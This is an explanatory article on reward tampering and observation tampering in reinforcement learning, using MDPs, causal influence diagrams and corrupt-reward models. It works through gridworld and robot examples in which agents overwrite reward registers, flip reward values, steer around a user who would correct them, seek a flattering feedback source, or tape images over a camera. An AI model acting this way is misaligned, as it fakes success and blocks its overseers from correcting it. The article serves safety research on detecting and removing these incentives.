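# Reward tampering, observation tampering and the delusion box: how to model them and remove the incentive

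## Background: states, rewards and causal diagrams

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward at each step, and learns to maximize the total. The designer chooses rewards that ought to be high when the task goes well and leaves the agent to find out how to get them. Reward tampering is a failure in which the agent raises its reward by interfering with the sensors or program that produce it, instead of doing the intended task. Observation tampering is the closely related case in which the agent alters its own observations, for instance with a delusion box, a hypothetical device that rewrites observations before they reach the agent.

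An older word for some of this behaviour is wireheading, which comes from science fiction about electrodes in the brain. The rats in Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) wireheaded by pressing a lever that sent current into their own brains. Thompson's *James Olds* (1999) reprints Olds's account of a hungry rat that stopped at the point in a maze where it received the current and never went on to the food. In AI research, the word now means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of pursuing what the reward should encourage (Africa and Ting, 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*). *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) distinguishes wireheading from "farming", in which an agent repeats a rewarded event, such as dropping a key and picking it up again, without tampering with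 the reward channel.

### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions open to the agent, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s) gives a number for each state. (In some versions the reward depends on the action too.)

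At each time step t, the environment is in state Sₜ, and the agent receives the reward Rₜ = R(Sₜ) and picks an action Aₜ. The transition function then determines the probability of each possible next state Sₜ₊₁. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards over the episode.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The designer therefore has to include in the state everything else that affects what happens next. If a low battery makes a robot move more slowly, for example, the state has to include the battery level. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, add that an MDP assumes separate time steps, an agent free to choose its actions, and transition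 probabilities that stay the same over time. They consider these assumptions fairly mild, since a modeller can use short time steps and include as much in the state as the application needs, from the positions of dirt and obstacles for a robot vacuum cleaner to the entire physical universe for an agent at large in the world. But they question the assumption that a designer can give each state a numerical reward such that collecting high rewards amounts to doing the task.

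Their running example is a gridworld, a toy environment made of square cells. It contains rocks and diamonds, and the agent pushes one of these by walking into it from an adjacent cell. Part of the grid is a goal area, and the reward at time t is

Rₜ = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area).

The state consists of the positions of the agent and every rock and diamond. The agent receives a reward at every step, so it earns more by delivering a diamond sooner. Suppose an episode has 20 states and one diamond, and the agent gets the diamond into the goal area by the tenth state. It then collects 1 in each of the last eleven states, for a total of 11. If it also pushed in a rock, the reward would drop to 0 for as long as both stayed there. The optimal policy is therefore to take the diamond in by the quickest route and keep the rocks out, as the designer intended.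 In this version the agent can only move and push; other versions add cells where it can change the scoring or its own view.

### When the agent does not see the state

Most real agents rely on sensors and can't access the state directly. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The states still evolve as in an MDP, but the agent receives only the observations.

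A single observation can fit many states, so a good policy usually needs memory. Such a policy has the form π(Aₜ | O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ), meaning that the agent chooses each action based on the whole history of observations and actions. In a rocks-and-diamonds world where only nearby cells are visible, an agent that walks away from the diamond has to remember where the diamond was.

A common way to compress the history is a belief state, a probability b(s) for each state the environment might be in. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is proportional to

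O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum is the prediction from the old belief, and the factor in front corrects it according to how well s′ explains the observation. The accuracy of this correction depends on the observation function in the agent's model. If something covers a camera and the model still treats the lens as clear, the belief can become less accurate. Under partial observation, an action can also be worth taking solely because it improves the agent's information, which is never the case in a fully known MDP.

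### Intended and observed reward

In an ordinary MDP, a single reward function both represents what the designer wants and determines the reward the agent gets. Everitt and colleagues separate the intended reward, which would encourage the intended task, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. Africa and Ting make the same distinction in a POMDP, where the intended reward R*(s) depends on the true state and the implemented reward R̃(o), which the agent optimizes, depends only on the observation. In one of their cases, a language model grades its own answer and receives the grade as its reward, so R* is the real quality of the answer and R̃ is whatever grade the model writes down.

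The reward process is everything that produces the observed reward. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a camera pointed at the floor, and its owner wants clean floors. An onboard program, the implemented reward function, turns the pictures into a score, such as the percentage of floor that looks clean. The owner can adjust the program through a phone app, perhaps to make the kitchen count double. The camera, program and app are all parts of the reward process. The intended reward is the share of the floor that *is* clean, weighted as the owner would like, and no component of the robot holds that number.

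The intended and observed rewards can differ without the robot causing the difference. A smear on the lens lowers the score of a clean floor, and a bug in the program may count a white rug as dirt. Such a difference is tampering only if the agent's own actions improperly changed the reward process, so a model of tampering has to represent cause and effect.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Squares are decision nodes, which represent the agent's choices. Diamonds are utility nodes, which represent the quantities whose sum the agent maximizes. In reinforcement learning, these are the rewards. Circles are chance nodes, which represent everything else, such as states and observations.

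A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node at the arrow's start can causally influence the node at its end. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it decides. The agent's policy can depend only on these values. The diagram shows only the structure, so a full model also needs a probability distribution for each chance and utility node, given the nodes with arrows into it. The agent then supplies the distributions for its decisions.

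An MDP with three states and two actions has these arrows:

| Arrows | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ → S₂ → S₃ | solid | each state depends on the one before |
| A₁ → S₂, A₂ → S₃ | solid | each action affects the next state |
| S₁ → R₁, S₂ → R₂, S₃ → R₃ | solid | the reward function computes each reward from the state |
| S₁ ⇢ A₁, S₂ ⇢ A₂ | dotted | the agent knows the present state when it acts |

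The diagram for a POMDP also has an observation node below each state, with a solid arrow from the state to the observation. The information links then start from the observations. An unknown reward function is another chance node, with arrows into every reward and no information link to any action. The agent's later actions then also get information links from earlier states, actions and rewards, because these are evidence about the hidden function.

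*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines a directed path as one whose arrows all point the same way. For example, A → B → C is a directed path from A to C, while A ← B → C is a path between A and C but not a directed one. In a causal influence diagram, no directed path leads back to its starting point.

### Reading incentives off the diagram

An instrumental goal is an event that the agent can cause and that raises its observed reward. In a causal diagram, the agent can affect X only if a directed path runs from one of its decisions to X, and X can affect the reward only if a directed path runs from X to a reward node. **Influencing X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.** In the three-state MDP, S₂ meets this condition because it lies on the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, which an agent uses when it pushes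 a diamond into the goal area. S₁ does not meet it because no action comes before S₁.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a formal version for diagrams with one decision. They compare the utility an optimal agent expects with what it would expect if X, and only X, responded as though the agent had made some decision d. If the two differ under every optimal policy, there is an "instrumental control incentive" on X. They show that a diagram admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If no such path exists, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so the two expectations are equal. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, they construct probabilities under which the incentive appears. To apply the result to an MDP, which has many decisions, a modeller can treat the choice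 of a whole policy as one decision, or fix the policies for later steps in advance.

Their example of a content recommender shows how a designer might use this. The system picks posts to maximize clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the user's opinions lie on a directed path from decision to reward, and the system may have an incentive to shift them. The proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user. This removes the arrow from the changed opinions to the reward, and with it the incentive to change them. The model must predict the original user's clicks, because a model that reflects the effects of earlier posts would restore the incentive. More recently, *MONA* (2025) used the same theorem to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that optimizes only the current step's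 reward. An ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas the myopic agent's incentive is limited to the immediate state and the rewards attached to it.

**If every directed path from X to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the only reason to influence X is to make it more informative about something else.** X then affects the reward only through how well the agent chooses those actions, and an agent gains nothing by misleading itself. This assumes that the later actions serve the same reward as the earlier ones. An agent may well gain by misleading a decision-maker with a different objective.

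*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. The tracker's firmware can affect fitness only through the path firmware → step count → recommendation → fitness, so better firmware is valuable only because it provides better information. Physical activity also has a direct arrow into fitness, so raising it would help even if the recommendation stayed the same. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone is not worth influencing, because it adds no information to the step count the system already has. The system cannot influence the firmware here, and the analysis concerns what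 it would gain if it could. With several decisions, an early action might well improve a sensor that a later action depends on.

Under both rules, a missing path rules an incentive out, but a path that is present shows only that one is possible, because the probabilities behind an arrow may make its effect zero. For example, the diagram of the rocks-and-diamonds world with three states and two actions has paths from A₁ to R₂ and R₃. But if every rock and diamond starts four pushes from the goal area, no choice of actions changes any reward, so the agent has no incentive to push anything. The diagram is the same for a grid where the diamond starts next to the goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram also can't show which of two possible incentives is stronger.

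A causal diagram can rule out an incentive only if the diagram is correct. Each missing arrow is a claim that one thing cannot affect another. Designers know many of the arrows because they chose the agent's inputs and objective, but they can overlook others. In some versions of Super Mario, for example, certain sequences of moves make the game execute arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to set its own score. A diagram based on the game's rules would have no arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score, so readers would wrongly conclude that the moves could not affect the program.

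## Checking whether a model can describe tampering at all

A modeller can easily add a missing arrow to a causal diagram, but it is harder to fix an ordinary MDP's inability to distinguish tampering from other behaviour. Someone modelling a robot as an MDP must decide whether the state includes the reward process. If it doesn't, no action in the model can tamper with anything. If it does, the model contains the tampering behaviour but doesn't mark it as tampering.

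### Leaving the reward process out of the state

Suppose the state in the robot vacuum cleaner example records only the robot's position and the location of the dirt. The reward is R(S), where the function R is fixed by the definition of the problem. The robot's actions can change S but not R, so a given state earns the same reward whatever the robot did beforehand. An analyst would find no tampering in this model because the model can't describe it, so the search wouldn't show whether the real robot would tamper.

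In the real robot, the reward is a number that a program writes into a memory register. Suppose the robot finds a way to overwrite the register with a 10. The floor is as dirty as before, so the model predicts a reward of 1, but the robot receives 10. The reward now depends on an earlier action that the state does not record, which violates the Markov property. As with the battery level, the modeller should add the register to the state.

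In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, even if it sits inside the robot's body. They always place the reward computation outside the agent, because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent therefore cannot choose a reward of 10 the way it can choose to turn left. It may still be able to influence the reward computation through its actions, just as the robot changes the dirt, which is also part of the environment. Drawing the boundary there does not put the reward register out of the robot's reach, which has to be done through engineering.

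A modeller can leave out changes to the agent as well as the reward register. Everitt and Hutter (2018) note in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that POMDPs treat the agent as separate from its environment, which can affect the agent only through observations. But things around a physical agent can damage or reprogram it, and the agent's own actions can cause this. Everitt and Hutter therefore add the agent's policy at each time step to the model, and let the state and the agent's last action alter it.

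### Folding the reward process into the state

Let Θ stand for the current settings of the implemented reward function, such as the contents of the register or the weights that the owner has set in the app. The observed reward is then R(S; Θ), the reward that a function with settings Θ gives to the physical state S. To put the settings into the state, define

X = (S, Θ) and R′(X) = R(S; Θ).

The new transition function gives the probability of each combination of next physical state and next settings. If these probabilities depend only on the present S, the present Θ and the action, the process is Markov. The function R′ never changes, because a change in Θ is now a change in its input. And for every possible course of events,

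Σₜ R′(Xₜ) = Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

so each policy earns the same total under both descriptions, and the same policies are optimal. The result is an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward function. Altering Θ has become one more way to reach a well-paid state, on a par with pushing a diamond into the goal area.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They study AI systems that can change the preferences of the people they serve, so their Θ is a person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens. A designer could score a complete course of events by the person's initial preferences, by the preferences the person has at each moment, or in many other ways. For any such score, Carroll and colleagues construct an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Its state contains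 the whole history, and its reward is 0 at every step except the last, when it equals the score of that history. If the designer scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment, the state only has to contain the current S and Θ, as above.

A modeller can always fold Θ into the state, but must first choose how to score each combined state. R′ scores each one by the reward function in place at the time. Carroll and colleagues object to treating this as the natural reading, because people have preferences about times when their preferences will have changed. Someone may now strongly dislike the prospect of being manipulated into contentment later, for example. To represent that dislike, the modeller must apply today's Θ to a future in which a different Θ is in force, and so must know which part of X is Θ. The folded MDP only attaches a number to each state, and its definition does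 not include the division of X into S and Θ.

### Two stories with the same tables

A small example shows what folding loses. A robot can be in one of two states, u or v, and has two actions, "wait" and "go". Waiting changes nothing. Going takes the robot from u to v, where it stays whatever it does next. The reward is 1 in u and 10 in v. Here are two stories that fit.

| Part of the MDP | Cleaning story | Register story |
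|---|---|---|
| State u, reward 1 | dust under the sofa | dust under the sofa, register working |
| State v, reward 10 | whole floor clean | dust under the sofa, register overwritten with 10 |
| Action "go" in u | clean under the sofa | overwrite the register |

In an episode of five states that starts in u, a robot that goes immediately collects 1 + 4 × 10 = 41 and one that always waits collects 5, so the optimal policy is to go immediately. This is what the owner hoped for in the cleaning story, but in the register story it means that the robot tampers with its reward and leaves the dust where it is.

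Suppose a test for tampering takes an MDP and a policy as input and returns a yes or a no. The two stories have the same states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and policy, so the test gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them. An MDP is enough to predict that an optimal robot will overwrite its register and how much reward it will gain, but not to determine whether the robot should have done so.

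Replacing the two coarse states with ones that list every speck of dust and every bit of memory would give the stories different tables, but the MDP still couldn't show whether a story involves tampering. A technician might build a robot to write a 10 into that register as a check on the memory chip. The physical states, actions and rewards can all match the detailed register story, yet this robot is doing its job. The difference is the designer's intention. A state that covered the whole universe would include the designer's brain and so, presumably, the intention, but someone would still have to specify which part of the state is the intention, and the MDP has no place to record that.

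In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. In another, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and on the couch, to exercise, which would give her energy. Before the change, both people rate the intervention at −100 and being left alone at 10. After it, they rate the intervention at 100 and being left alone at −100. A system that adds up the ratings at each step will intervene at every step if it has three or more. Over three steps, intervening gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing gets 30. Many people would object to this for Bob and might welcome it for Diana, even though the two models are mathematically identical.

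This pair is in one way more troubling than the robot's two stories, because Carroll and colleagues do keep Θ separate from S. Their model records that the system has changed the person's evaluations, but we still can't tell from it whether the change was legitimate. They acknowledge the obvious reply that the models are incomplete and should include whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that anyone could elicit all of this information for human preferences. The designer of a vacuum cleaner is better placed, because the task is narrower and the designer can state at least some of what was supposed to happen.

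### What a model has to add

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues gave a definition that shows what is missing. When people give an agent a reward function, they assume, openly or tacitly, that certain conditions will hold, and hope that under these conditions the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. Typical conditions are that the agent leaves the program's source code alone and does not interfere with the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. It follows, they write, that such tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". A model needs three further pieces of information:

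- which part of the environment counts as the implemented reward function
- what reward the designer intended
- which conditions the designer expected to hold

A version of the rocks-and-diamonds world shows why all three are necessary. Two grid cells hold the reward values for rocks and diamonds, and each value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its cell. Another cell represents the user, who sets both values correctly when the agent passes. The values start out wrong, with rocks earning +1 and diamonds −1. The conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or step on either value cell.

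Without the first piece of information, the value cells are just cells whose contents change when the agent walks on them, much as a rock moves when the agent pushes it. Even with the cells marked as the reward function, tampering can't be defined as "the agent changes the reward function", because walking past the user also changes it, and the designer was relying on that correction. Conversely, an agent that detours around the user leaves the reward function unchanged, but Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering because it prevents the correction.

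Adding the intended reward to the model is not enough to identify tampering either. A gap between the intended and observed rewards does not show that the agent tampered, because here the gap exists before the agent has done anything. An agent can also tamper and leave no gap. If it steps once on each value cell, the rewards become −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds, as the designer wanted, but the agent has still broken a condition, and the designer would be unwise to rely on it to stop there. Only the list of conditions separates these cases. Formally, the list is a set of state-action pairs, and nobody can derive it from the transition probabilities or the rewards. It takes one sentence to write down for a gridworld, but for a household robot, many of the conditions will be ones the owner never thought to mention.

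### The secure feedback assumption

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *REALab* that the difficulty comes from the **secure feedback assumption** in ordinary reinforcement learning. Under this assumption, no action of the agent can alter the feedback it learns from, so the reward it observes always matches the true reward. REALab is a simulation platform that stores the agent's reward in the positions of physical blocks, which the agent can push around.

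The assumption is often reasonable. In a simulated game, the reward usually travels through a channel that the simulated world does not affect, and laboratories often keep robots physically separate from the machines that compute their rewards. Kumar and colleagues expect the assumption to fail more often as AI systems take on tasks where people supply the feedback. In their main example, a personal assistant learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. If it gets the user hooked on addictive games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. In their model, the true reward, which the assistant never receives, is satisfaction according to a suitably idealized version of the preferences the user had before any manipulation.

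The example separates two uses of reward in an MDP. As evaluation, it measures how well the agent performs the intended task. As feedback, it is the information from which the agent learns. The agent must not be able to influence the evaluation and does not need to see it. Feedback has to reach the agent, so some physical process must produce and carry it, and the agent may be able to interfere with that process. Whoever poses the task defines the evaluation, while whoever builds the agent, possibly someone else, can choose the kind of feedback, such as ratings or demonstrations. Under the secure feedback assumption, one number can serve both purposes. In the cleaning story above, both rise from 1 to 10 when the robot goes to v. In the register story, the feedback rises to 10 but the evaluation stays at 1.

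This also explains why folding doesn't help. The folded MDP satisfies the secure feedback assumption, because the robot always receives exactly R′(X). But the assumption holds only because R′ includes whatever the robot has done to its register, and in the register example R′ no longer measures how clean the floors are.

Feedback is accurate if the reward the designer supplies represents what the designer wants. This is a separate assumption from secure feedback. Sutton and Barto warn about inaccurate feedback with the example of a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces and may learn to take them even if it loses the game. This is gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly chosen reward function without interfering with the reward process. To isolate tampering, Kumar and colleagues drop the assumption that feedback is secure but keep the assumption that it is accurate.

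An agent can score badly on the true reward because it tampered or because it never learned to find its way around. REALab therefore also measures the difference between the value written to a set of blocks and the value later read from them. This detects corruption of the feedback but not always its cause, since random exploration or the environment's ordinary physics can knock a block out of place. An agent may also disturb feedback that is irrelevant to its task and still perform well. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback needs. They advise comparing both measurements with those of a baseline agent.

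### Corrupt reward MDPs

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already built a model with two rewards. A corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, has the states, actions and transition function of an ordinary MDP. It also has an intended reward R*(s), which they call the true reward, and a corruption function C. In state s, the corruption function turns the intended reward into the observed reward:

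R̂(s) = Cₛ(R*(s)).

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent sees the state and R̂, but its performance depends on R*.

In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. C maps every intended reward to 1 when the robot is in the shower and leaves it unchanged in states where the sensor works.

The two stories about the vacuum cleaner fit this model if we divide their rewards by 10. In the cleaning story, R* is 0.1 in u and 1 in v, and C changes nothing. In the register story, R* is 0.1 in both states, and C turns it into 1 in v. The observed rewards are 0.1 in u and 1 in v in both stories, so the stories differ only in R* and C, and without these we are left with the same MDP as before. Since C depends on the state, the state has to record whether the robot has overwritten the register. The folded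 state X = (S, Θ) does this, so we can set R*(X) = R(S; Θ*) and R̂(X) = R(S; Θ), where Θ* stands for the intended settings.

A CRMDP supplies only one of the three missing pieces, the intended reward. Another of the paper's examples is a boat-racing agent that scored highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The boat never touched the scoring program, so this is gaming rather than tampering. But a CRMDP represents the lagoon the same way as the shower, with a high observed reward and a low intended reward. The paper deliberately groups these cases together as "reward corruption". To single out tampering, a modeller still has to mark the implemented reward function and list the conditions.

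The POMDP of Africa and Ting represents one cause more directly, because an action can raise the reward by changing the observation without affecting the state of the task.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Adding R* to a model lets the modeller tell the two stories apart, but not the agent, which sees only R̂. Everitt and colleagues made this limit precise in the 2017 paper with a theorem about regret. A policy's regret in an environment is how much less intended reward it gets, in expectation, than the best policy for that environment. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the environments the agent might be facing.

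Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the agent might face any combination of intended reward function and corruption function. Then, for any starting state and length of time, **even the best policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.**

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

1. Take any environment with intended reward R* and corruption function C. In its mirror image, the intended reward in each state is 1 − R*(s), and the corruption function first turns a reward r back into 1 − r and then applies C.
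2. The observed reward is the same in both, since Cₛ(1 − (1 − R*(s))) = Cₛ(R*(s)). The transitions are the same too. The agent therefore has the same experiences in both environments and behaves in the same way.
3. At every step, the two intended rewards add up to 1. If a policy expects a total of G over t steps in the original, it expects t − G in the mirror image.
4. Let M be the highest expected total that any policy can get in the original, and m the lowest. The policy's regret there is M − G. The highest possible total in the mirror image is t − m, so the regret there is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
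5. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. But M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original environment. Choosing the environment where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the house robot chooses at each of ten steps between standing in the shower and baking cakes, and observes a reward of 1 either way. In one environment, baking is worth 1, the shower is worth 0, and the sensor is faulty in the shower. In the other, the shower is worth 1, baking is worth 0, and the sensor is faulty in the kitchen. A robot that bakes for seven steps and showers for three has a regret of 3 in the first environment and 7 in the second. If it always bakes, the regrets are 0 and 10. The robot minimizes its worst-case regret by spending five steps on each, a policy it can follow without looking at its rewards, and its regret is then 5 in both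 environments, half the maximum.

People find the mirror image absurd because they know what robots and showers are for. The robot in the theorem lacks this information, so it can't tell whether the faulty reward is the high one in the shower or the one for cakes.

Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and intended reward. The theorem shows that any guarantee of good performance must rest on an assumption about how rewards go wrong, so the designer should state that assumption. It does not show that every real agent will do badly. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in certain safe states, for example when the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most a fixed number of the other states are corrupt. They rejected the alternative assumption that the observed reward is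 never off by more than a small amount, because their own examples violate it. The shower, for instance, gives the maximum observed reward and may be worth nothing. Even limited corruption can make an agent fail when it reasons carefully about which rewards to trust. One way to address this is to let the agent learn about states other than the one it is in.

### Is a corrupt reward MDP still an MDP?

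A sceptic could point out that a CRMDP is still Markov, because its next state depends only on the present state and action. If such a model can represent the shower, it seems wrong to say that MDPs fail to describe tampering.

The sceptic is right that tampering can be modelled with Markov dynamics, but the model can't have just a single secure reward. A CRMDP contains two ordinary MDPs with the same states, actions and transitions but different rewards. The MDP with reward R* describes the task, so its optimal policy is what the designer would like the robot to do. The other has reward R̂ and describes the robot's incentives, so its optimal policy is what a perfect maximizer of observed reward would do. In the register example, the robot has no reason to overwrite the register under R*, but doing so gains it 9 points per step under R̂, on the original scale. A modeller has to compare the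 two MDPs to see that the robot can gain reward from a change that doesn't improve the floor.

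## Adding the reward process and the sensors to the model

A corrupt reward MDP uses a single function, C, to represent everything that comes between the intended and the observed reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had used much the same design, with a "self-delusion function" that turns the true value of the state into the reward the agent receives.

Neither model shows whether the agent rewrote a program, misled a person or covered a camera. A remedy for one of these may not prevent the others, so a modeller needs separate variables for the reward function and for its inputs.

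### The settings of the reward function

The folded MDP split the state into a physical part Sₜ and the settings Θₜ of the reward function, but its definition then discarded the division. Everitt and colleagues keep it in what they call an MDP with a modifiable reward function. A modeller can build one in four steps:

1. Add the intended settings, Θ*. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*). These settings stay the same throughout the episode, and no action can change them.
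2. Add the implemented settings, Θₜ, which give the observed reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ).
3. Add an update rule, P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Sₜ, Aₜ, Θ*), which gives the probability of each possible next setting. It depends on Θ* because a user who knows what she wants can correct the settings. It depends on Sₜ and Aₜ because the agent can help her, get in her way or change the settings itself.
4. List the conditions under which the designer expects Θₜ to match Θ*.

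The physical state changes according to P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ), which does not depend on Θₜ. This simplifying assumption holds in the gridworld below, and Everitt and colleagues think it holds at least roughly in most realistic cases. It fails if others can read the agent's program and react to it. Game theorists study games in which players see each other's source code, and in these games a player may need to change its own reward function to get a good agreement.

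In the causal diagram, the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ represents ordinary work, such as pushing a diamond into the goal area, and the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ represents a change to the settings. The user's correction also takes the second path, so the modeller still needs the list of conditions to recognize tampering.

### A gridworld with a changeable reward function

In the gridworld with two value cells and a user, Θₜ consists of one number for diamonds and one for rocks. The observed reward at each step is

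Rₜ = (diamond value) × (diamonds in the goal area) + (rock value) × (rocks in the goal area).

The intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and the episode starts with these reversed. The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If the agent gathers all three in the goal area, the intended reward is therefore 1 − 2 = −1 per step, whatever the settings happen to be. The observed reward depends on the settings:

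| Diamond value, rock value | How they come about | Observed reward with all three items in | Best-paid contents of the goal area | Observed reward for those | Intended reward for those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 | starting values | 1 | both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| +1, −1 | the user corrects them | −1 | the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| +1, +1 | the agent steps once on the diamond's value cell | 3 | all three | 3 | −1 |
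| −1, −1 | the agent steps once on the rocks' value cell | −3 | nothing | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes observed reward should set both values to +1 and fill the goal area with everything it can find. It then observes a reward of 3 per step while the intended reward is −1. Changing both values to +1 from their starting values takes a single step on the diamond's cell. The agent should also then stay away from the user, since she would set the rock value back to −1.

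Suppose we wall off the value cells so the agent can't step on them. The agent still has a reason to tamper, because meeting the user lowers its maximum reward from 2 to 1 per step. It gets more reward by walking around her and delivering rocks, the worst of the four outcomes for the designer.

Whether tampering yields more reward depends on how much time is left. In an episode of 100 states, suppose an honest agent passes the user and has the diamond in place by the tenth state. It collects 1 in each of the last 91 states. A tampering agent has to carry three items. If it has them all in place by state 40, it collects 3 × 61 = 183 over the last 61 states, while the intended reward over the same period is −61. The tampering agent collects more than the honest one as long as it finishes by state 70.

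A standard agent chooses this because of how it scores its plans. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent predicts the complete state at every future step k under each possible policy and adds up the rewards R(Sₖ; Θₖ). The complete state includes the settings, so the agent scores each future step by the settings that will be in force at that step. A plan that changes the settings therefore gets credit for the higher rewards that follow. An agent that scored the whole future by today's settings would give the plan no such credit. The only exception they mention is a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward, since the agent then has nothing to gain.

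The agent doesn't need to know that the value cells are part of its reward function. Many agents learn a model that predicts their reward from experience. If such an agent crosses the value cells a few times by accident, a good model will come to predict more reward from rocks after a crossing, and the agent will start to prefer policies that go to those cells.

Experiments with trained agents gave the expected result. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a 2019 post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a version of the grid that borrows from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Words in the grid determine which object earns the reward, and the agent can push the words around. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent earns the most reward by first pushing the reward word and then collecting rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent soon learned to do this. It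 collected more reward than an agent redesigned not to tamper, but far fewer diamonds.

More recently, in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a variant in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. They trained a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a common type of agent that learns to estimate the future reward of each action. It learned to exploit the switch, while a DDQN trained on the intended reward went for the diamonds. Both results come from small grids where the means of tampering are easy to reach, so they show what a standard agent learns once it has found a way to tamper, but not how often it would find one in other environments.

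### When the settings come from feedback

An agent can also change Θₜ without modifying the program. Many systems learn their reward function from feedback, such as a user's choices between two examples of the agent's behaviour. We can add this feedback to the diagram as another chance node, Dₜ, which depends on the state. The settings Θₜ depend on the feedback so far, so the agent can tamper with them through the path A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → Θ₂ → R₂.

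Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing an expert and a fool. Before the episode, the intended values for diamonds and rocks are each set at random to −1 or +1. An agent that visits the expert learns the correct values. The fool reports +1 for both, whatever the intended values are. A simple reward model uses the values reported by whichever of them the agent has visited.

Suppose again that there are one diamond and two rocks and that all four combinations of values are equally likely. After visiting the expert, the agent can get at most 3, 1, 2 or 0 per step, depending on the combination, for an average of 1.5. After visiting the fool, it always observes 3, so an agent that maximizes observed reward visits the fool. But the average intended reward for gathering everything is 0, because each item is as likely to be unwanted as wanted.

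One less abstract example is a robot that receives feedback through a button on its head and presses it by banging its head against a wall. In another, an AI system runs a city according to preferences that residents submit online. While testing a better web form, it discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and it soon approves its own actions, including this self-approval.

### Adding the sensors

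So far the reward function has computed its result directly from Sₜ. A real one gets its information from sensors, so the next addition is an observation function:

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ).

Θᴼₜ stands for the settings of the sensors, such as the direction of a camera or anything stuck to its lens. The observed reward is now R(Oₜ; Θₜ), while the intended reward still depends on the physical state.

The agent and the reward function may receive different observations. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner could navigate with a laser scanner while its reward function scores the floor using a ceiling camera. The model therefore needs two variables, Oᴿₜ for the reward function's observation and Oᴬₜ for the agent's. The two are equal if the agent and the reward function share a camera, and Everitt and colleagues take this shared case as their default.

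The paths from an action to a reward are now:

| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| A₁ → S₂ → Oᴿ₂ → R₂ | pushing a diamond into the goal area |
| A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ | stepping on a value cell |
| A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → Θ₂ → R₂ | asking the fool |
| A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → Oᴿ₂ → R₂ | taping a picture of a diamond to the camera |

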